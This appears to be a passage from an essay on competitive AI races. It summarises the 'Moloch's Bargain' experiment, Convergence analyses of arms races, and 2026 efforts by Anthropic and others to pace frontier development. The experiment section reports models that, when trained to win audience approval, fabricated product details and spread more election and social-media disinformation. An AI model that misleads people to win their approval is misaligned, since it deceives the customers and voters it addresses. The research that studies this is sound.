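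El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested on a small scale whether competitive pressure makes AI systems behave worse. They trained two small language models (programs that learn to produce text), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences in three settings: sales, elections and social media. For each setting they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training, and another 1,024 for testing.

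In the sales task, the model wrote competing pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but with different biographies, wrote down their thoughts and picked a favourite. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitch most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' thoughts. Neither method directly rewarded dishonesty, and the models were instructed to stay truthful.

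El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages against the source material. The table below shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points, and the last two columns give the share of messages with the problem.

| Model and task | Gain | Problem | Before | After |
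|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric in the election messages also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose too, from a low base. Among the smaller failures, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as at least 78.

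The paper's abstract makes the pattern look starker than this. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the last row of the table, where disinformation rose from about 17 messages in a thousand to 48. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another. For elections, it sets Llama's 4.9-point gain beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

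In most rows, success rises and honesty falls, as in Shovelain's slide, but there are two exceptions. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, as a model might if it could still improve on both. Qwen became more misleading in sales but hardly sold any better. Under the other training method, its misrepresentation rose by 57% for a gain of less than a tenth of a point, which looks more like a Goodhart failure than a conflict of optimization. The experiment shows that training for approval often makes models less honest, but not that they had to become less honest to win.

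Simulated audiences are also a weak substitute for real ones. When El and Zou described the simulated people by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, the models still became more persuasive, and populism and misrepresentation still rose. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness was real. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received the product, so they couldn't return a case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

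The experiment also left out most features of a real race. The training pitches came from the same model, so no rival company was responding, and nobody had a reputation to lose. Companies also sometimes hold back. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task, though it had no comparable block on sales or social media.

### Is the lead worth having?

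Between states, the usual argument for racing is that whoever gets powerful AI first will decide the future. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) takes this argument apart. Mateusz wrote it at Convergence, and worked out many of the details in conversation with Shovelain. It finds four claims in the case for an American race:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough of an advantage "to achieve complete world domination".
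- It would be good if the United States got there first.
- The United States can get there from its present position, soon enough to justify the cost.
- Racing is its best bet even if rivals react by racing too, or worse.

People usually argue about the last claim and take the other three for granted. Mateusz concentrates on the third. Being much more powerful than an opponent often isn't enough to impose anything on them, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and its advantage over China is far smaller. Even the people of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age technology, have kept the modern world out. (That example is weak, since nobody has much to gain by conquering them, and the post partly concedes this.)

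Advocates of racing reply that AI will soon improve itself, so a small lead will quickly become a huge one. Mateusz answers that nobody knows what self-improvement requires or where it stops. This is still true but less reassuring than it was. By late 2026 the head of a leading AI company was proposing a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

The post then covers the case where the advantage never becomes decisive. Both sides could end up with better weapons in a stand-off like the Cold War. If the United States did get moderately ahead, it would have to use its lead before China caught up, and it isn't clear how. The United States didn't attack Moscow in the 1950s, when it was ahead in nuclear weapons. Sabotage by hacking is another option, but Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China would be a harder target.

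In the earlier example of two rival countries, this is the outcome where both move to (6, 8) and neither gains on the other. Mateusz recommends de-escalation instead, with enough transparency for each side to verify that the other is keeping its commitments. Without verification, one side could profit by breaking a pact that the other kept, as Mike could on the lake.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a Convergence report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes the opposite assumption, that superintelligent AI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states are rational and know this. A state that expects to lose the race then has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. Both sides have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the winner's power may end up with a small group that erodes the democracy the race was supposed to protect. If both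 pieces are right, racing is a bad idea whether or not the advantage is achievable.

Neither piece fully answers the objection that China will race whatever the United States does. Mateusz found no sign that China was seeking world domination through AI, and warned that an American crash programme could provoke the race it was meant to win. That judgement dates from early 2025 and would need rechecking before anyone relied on it.

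Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objected in April 2026 that going fast may not benefit even a selfish racer. An invented example shows when she would be right. A and B are evenly matched, and each can go fast or slowly. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one goes fast and 50% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a fast racer beats a slow one 70% of the time. Winning is worth 100. The table gives A's average payoff under two assumptions about how bad losing is.

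| | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 45 | 54 |
| A goes fast, B slowly | 49 | 53.2 |
| A goes slowly, B fast | 21 | 30.8 |
| Both go fast | 25 | 30 |

If losing is worth nothing, A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If losing is worth 20, perhaps because safe AI built by a rival would still cure diseases, A does better by going slowly whatever B does. A's better choice changes when losing is worth about 17, without A having to be less selfish or to trust B.

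The slide depends partly on what the racers believe. A racer who is convinced that the winner will dominate the world will see almost no value in a future where they lose, and will accept a large risk to avoid it. If Mateusz is right that the winner probably couldn't dominate anyone, losing is less bad and the case for speed is weaker.

### Shovelain on Anthropic

Shovelain has commented directly on Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. In *evhub's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger asked what the company should be doing differently. One reader replied that it shouldn't push the frontier of capabilities at all. The reader thought Anthropic could stay slightly behind its competitors, and that a model 25% worse might not be much less profitable.

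Shovelain agreed, judging that, compared with a world without Anthropic, the company's marginal contribution to safety "probably doesn't offset" its contribution to the race. After weighing cases by probability and impact, Shovelain thought there were more where Anthropic made the race worse than where its extra safety work, relative to OpenAI or DeepMind, was critical to a good outcome. The comment gives no estimates of probability or impact, so it is an informed opinion that is hard to check.

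The circle from earlier illustrates the reader's suggestion of staying slightly behind. Moving from (0, 10) to about (4.4, 9) gives up a tenth of the competitiveness and recovers nearly half of the values. A real AI company may not face a curve like that, because investors and customers may abandon the second-best model.

In another comment, Shovelain suggested that 30% of funds could go to AI safety research, and that the diversion would probably go unnoticed amid the general froth of venture capital. But such funding might limit what safety organisations can say. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that organisations that depend on wealth from Anthropic become less able to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even while it behaves well.

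Shovelain also listed events for which an AI company could agree on a response in advance. If the company drifts from its values, it could replace its board and chief executive. If dangerous AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, it could shut down or switch to less advanced products. If it becomes enormously rich, a windfall clause would apply. Such promises are easiest to make before the event, when nobody yet knows what the company will have to give up to keep them. They don't bind rivals, though, so if one company shuts down, the others can keep racing.

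### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their employers are in the race, and none of them could provide this alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once recommended that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI. By November he was arguing for limits as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on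 AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

Anthropic also slowed down on its own. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay, which Amodei calls very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

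The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks is a lot for one company to give up, but the effect could be this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its rivals didn't stop. If the estimate is right, well over nine-tenths of the sacrifice doesn't postpone the danger. Anthropic is like a lone farmer who pays $300 for a filter that saves each farm on the lake $1.

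The delay may still do some good. Better security would protect Anthropic's model whatever its rivals did, and a company that has already accepted a disadvantage is more believable when it asks for a law. Under joint limits, the same six weeks would set each company back much less relative to its rivals, because all of them would be delayed.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, because Shovelain counts political success as a form of competitiveness, and safety rules that a rich company can easily afford may keep smaller ones out. But a rule isn't bad just because a company profits from it. Steve would profit from a binding pact on the lake, and so would everyone else. A more useful question is whether a given rule constrains Anthropic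 as tightly as it does its competitors.

An American law also wouldn't apply to China. Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long American companies could slow down together and stay ahead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.
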